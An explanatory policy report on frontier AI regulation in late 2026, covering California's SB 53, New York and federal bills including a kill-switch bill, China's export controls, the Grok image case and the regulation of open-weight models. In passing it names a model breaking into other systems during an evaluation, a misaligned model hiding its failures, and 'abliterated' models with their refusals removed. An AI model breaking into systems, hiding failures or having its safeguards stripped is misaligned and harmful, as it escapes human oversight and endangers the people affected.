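California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets a threshold ten times the EU figure. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the statutory definitions on Counsel Stack, an online law library. The count includes the training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

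Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Frontier developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report safety concerns. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report on the dangers of using their models internally. The law does not exempt foreign developers or open-weight models.

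SB 53 doesn't require any particular safeguard. A large developer must follow its own framework, but it decides what to promise in it and may revise it if it publishes its reasons. The law can therefore stop a company from quietly ignoring its own policy, as reviewers suspected xAI of doing, but it can't make a fast follower adopt a classifier that a leading developer uses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach, including the $500 million threshold, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A related Illinois bill, SB 315, was still pending in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was counting SB 315 among the state laws on frontier safety.

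### Z.ai and the two thresholds

GLM-5.3 could build browser exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, so its developer, Z.ai, is a good test of who these state laws leave out. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, and reports that its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace it would be $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Because California's test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, Z.ai would first count as large in 2029.

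Revenue is a poor guide to what such a company can spend. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. If Z.ai sold new shares worth 1% of its market value, it would raise about six times that revenue.

The revenue threshold doesn't matter yet, though, because Z.ai seems to fall below the computing threshold as well. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October 2026, nobody had estimated any released Chinese model at more than 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, Z.ai is not a frontier developer under California's SB 53 and has none of the law's duties, not even the basic report.

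If Z.ai's next model used five times as much computing power as the largest Chinese models so far, it would cross the law's threshold. Z.ai would then have to publish the basic report, disclose critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It would still not need a safety framework or a published assessment of catastrophic risk. The duties it did have would be hard to enforce, because the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. California would also have to pursue a company based in Beijing, although Z.ai does sell its models through American cloud services.

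Legislators had reasons for setting the line high. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use but cannot be sure what the model will be able to do, and a university or start-up below the line avoids the paperwork. But Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how the computing power needed for a given capability falls over time. If it halved every year, a capability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and fewer than the threshold after that. A fixed threshold therefore tends to catch the developer that reaches a dangerous capability first and miss those that reach it later. From 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

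### What Washington has asked for

No federal law requires developers to make frontier models safe. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

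On 4 August, White House officials told American companies in a private meeting how the programme would work. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that unnamed sources, the only basis for public accounts of the meeting, told Bloomberg the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which summarises American news reports, adds that the framework also excludes American open-weight models. Only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities would go to the government before release, though officials might review an open-weight model later if it made a breakthrough.

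CAISI still tested Chinese models that anyone could download, but a test after release comes too late to keep the weights from the public. The framework therefore offers early testing for the models that are easiest to fix after release. This would have been hard to avoid, because Moonshot has little reason to give an unreleased model to a voluntary American programme.

The US government has been much firmer with a closed developer. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for customers worldwide. Officials could not have restricted access to GLM-5.3 in this way once Z.ai had published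 it.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. The controls are meant to prevent models from breaking into other systems, which is the lesson of the Hugging Face attack. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Mistral.

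Two bills in Congress would impose legal duties on developers. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, defying such an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, that the company offers as a service, and that earn it at least $500 million a year.

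These conditions leave out open-weight models. The newsletter writer Zvi observes in *AI #179 Part 2* that such models "cannot have a kill switch", so requiring one would amount to a ban. He supports the bill but notes that it also would not cover a new system at first, when its faults are least known, because the system would have no revenue from the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that an incident would have to occur outside structured testing to count, whereas the Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation.

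The FRONTIER Act is broader. Like SB 53, its threshold starts at 10²⁶ operations, and any developer above that would have to produce transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. The strictest duty, assessment by a government-licensed verifier, would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds, which would release developers from duties, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Chinese followers would mostly escape the act for the same reason Z.ai escapes SB 53.

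Neither bill had reached a House floor vote by late November. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in January.

### China at home and abroad

Chinese law closely regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public at home. Rules in force since August 2023 make providers responsible for what their services produce. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register the service's algorithms. The rules don't apply to a model whose developer doesn't offer it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company may have detailed duties for its domestic chatbot but none, under these rules, for model weights that people download abroad.

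Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights whenever it chose, and so must have found the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tolerable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise people online in China, with or without AI. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to lead to a crackdown.

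Two months after he wrote, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft consistent with what he had written. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies need a licence to export or may not export at all. Ding and Anderson report that it would ban outright the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

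The draft would also require licences for the weights and core technology of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need one if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety. A developer could therefore need a licence because its model was unusually safe. Kimi K3 is large enough to need a licence. Z.ai had no model that big by October, but one of its models could need a licence because of its rank.

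That oddity suggests the licences have more than one purpose. ChinaTalk interprets them mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and the ban on cyber tools as a state security measure. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson justifies all the controls on safety grounds, citing the risk that non-state groups might misuse the technology.

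The effect on open weights is uncertain. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. If officials grant those licences freely, followers could keep publishing most of their models. According to ChinaTalk, companies also have a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules become final. The cyber ban would matter more to other countries, because it could force a developer to remove offensive cyber skills from a model before publishing the weights. Its effect would depend heavily on whether officials treat a general-purpose model that is good at hacking as an attack tool.

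All but one part of this was still a draft at the start of December, and a Reuters source expected approval before the end of 2026. The exception took effect immediately, on 16 October, when companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. In early November, an official at China's main economic planning agency said the agency was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers, according to Ding and Anderson, but the announcement created no duties.

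### Coverage by developer

The table shows where ten developers stood in early December 2026. It assumes that the five American companies have each trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, which is likely but hard to confirm because they don't publish the figures.

| Developer | EU duties for systemic risk | California now, New York from January | White House accord | Chinese rules for public services |
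|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes; signed the code | All duties | Signed | No |
| Google | Yes; signed the code | All duties | Signed | No |
| OpenAI | Yes; signed the code | All duties | Signed | No |
| Meta | Yes; refused the code | All duties | Signed | No |
| xAI | Yes; signed the safety chapter | All duties | Signed | No |
| Mistral | Depends on the model; signed the code | Probably none | No | No |
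| Alibaba | Depends on the model | None yet | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Depends on the model | None yet | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | Depends on the model | None yet | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | Depends on the model | None yet | No | Yes |

Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, so it would be subject to California's full set of duties with its first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company has said it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so this is a realistic prospect.

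### The Grok images

The clearest recent example of governments forcing a safeguard on a reluctant developer involves xAI, which the laws on frontier models do cover. In late December 2025, the company made it easy for users of X, its social network, to edit photographs other people had posted with its Grok model. Users quickly began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

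Other companies had already learned this lesson. When Reuters reporters later asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama to make images of this kind, all three declined. The safeguard was thus available and widely used. xAI had full control of its service but was unwilling to apply the safeguard before release.

On 2 January 2026, India's technology ministry ordered X to act and gave it 72 hours to report back. On 9 January, X limited image editing in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, who could still edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Also on 14 January, X said it would stop Grok's account on X from making such edits, including for paying users.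 The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

The company announced the missing safeguard within 12 days of the first government order. Bad publicity probably contributed, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the law. The fix was incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, often telling it that the person in the photograph had not consented, and it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In a second round later in January, it did so for 29 of 43.

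For all of this, governments relied on laws about online platforms and illegal images rather than laws about frontier models. SB 53 had just come into force, but it deals with catastrophes, and the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The platform and image laws don't depend on how much computing power a developer uses, so they could also apply to a small follower's service.

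They worked quickly here because the images were public, the victims could complain, and xAI ran the only service that needed fixing. If somebody makes the same images at home with an open-weight model, the police may be able to prosecute that person, but no company can turn the model off. If a misaligned model hides its failures, people might not know to complain.

### Control after release

After a developer publishes a model, officials can still act on the people and companies that distribute it, run it, or supply the equipment. Khawam argues that export controls can work at this stage if governments choose the right chokepoints.

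Hosting sites are the easiest for the law to reach. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes that many "abliterated" models, versions with their refusals removed, are available on Hugging Face, an American site. A law could require the site to take them down. This would stop some casual users, but others could get the files from a foreign site or from each other, since storing a copy is much cheaper than running it.

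That difference makes cloud companies a better target for controls. Most people who want to use a model the size of Kimi K3 have to rent the machines. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer Chinese models to their customers. A host that runs the model itself can screen requests and close accounts, much as OpenAI does, even if Moonshot built none of those safeguards. A law could require every host of a sufficiently capable model to do this, and local courts would be able to reach the host.

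Rented machines are harder to supervise when customers install the software themselves, because the host can see who is paying and how much computing power they use, but not what they ask the model to do. Hosts in other countries may have no duty to supervise their customers. As smaller models improve, more people will be able to run them on their own machines.

Controls on chips act earlier, while a follower is still training its models. They may delay the follower and so lengthen the lead time, but they don't affect weights that are already public. They are also hard to enforce. The Straits Times reports that in July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell processors, and Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. A chip shortage can even encourage open releases. Webster points out that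 a company benefits from letting users run its current model elsewhere if it doesn't have enough processors to serve them all while training the next one.

Businesses that build on open-weight models are easy to find and usually obey the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a European product can take on the provider's duties. Governments can also refuse to buy products that contain untested models. Such rules would help most against misaligned behaviour and hijacking, which businesses want to prevent anyway, but would do nothing about criminals who use the same weights.

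### Whether safety law protects the leaders

Critics suspect that safety rules suit the companies that ask for them. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the leading companies' calls to slow development come at a "very suspicious" time, just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned officials in Washington about Chinese open-weight models. If governments restricted those models, customers would have fewer alternatives.

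Both critics also think the leaders' fears are at least partly sincere. A company can be right about a danger and also profit from the remedy, so the evidence has to come from people with less to gain. Some of it does, including the British and Beijing tests of Chinese models, but those results don't establish that a ban would be the right response.

The laws themselves also fit the accusation poorly. SB 53 and both bills in Congress impose their heaviest duties on the largest developers and leave most open-weight followers alone. Z.ai doesn't reach the threshold, so a law of this kind would be a poor way for the leaders to hold it back. Zvi complains that opponents describe such bills as attacks on open source even when the bills place no restrictions on open models and impose expensive requirements on the closed laboratories.

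The objection is stronger against particular provisions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and barring states from making their own. A single national rule would save every developer work, but it would also give the largest companies one place to lobby and protect them from stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would put one Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement. Zvi warns that if this official had no interest in enforcing the rules, nobody else could, because the states would have lost the power to do so.

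The market for audits could also favour incumbents. Amuse on X, a commentator's newsletter, acknowledges that the bill's licensed assessments would apply only to very large companies, but warns that if few firms qualify as assessors, a growing company could wait months for approval, a delay that an established one can withstand. The bill would have a government watchdog study the assessor market every year. Licensing more assessors would also help, as long as they didn't compete by being lenient.

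Leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to those that regularly publish capable open-weight models after independent risk evaluations. This condition would reduce the commercial advantage of the exemption and give customers an alternative to Chinese models. It would also lead developers to release more weights, which cannot be recalled, so the proposal's safety would depend on the quality of the evaluations.

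Trahan has since moved towards the critics on state law. On 19 November, she published an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws and keeping more protective ones. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not yet produced bill text for it.
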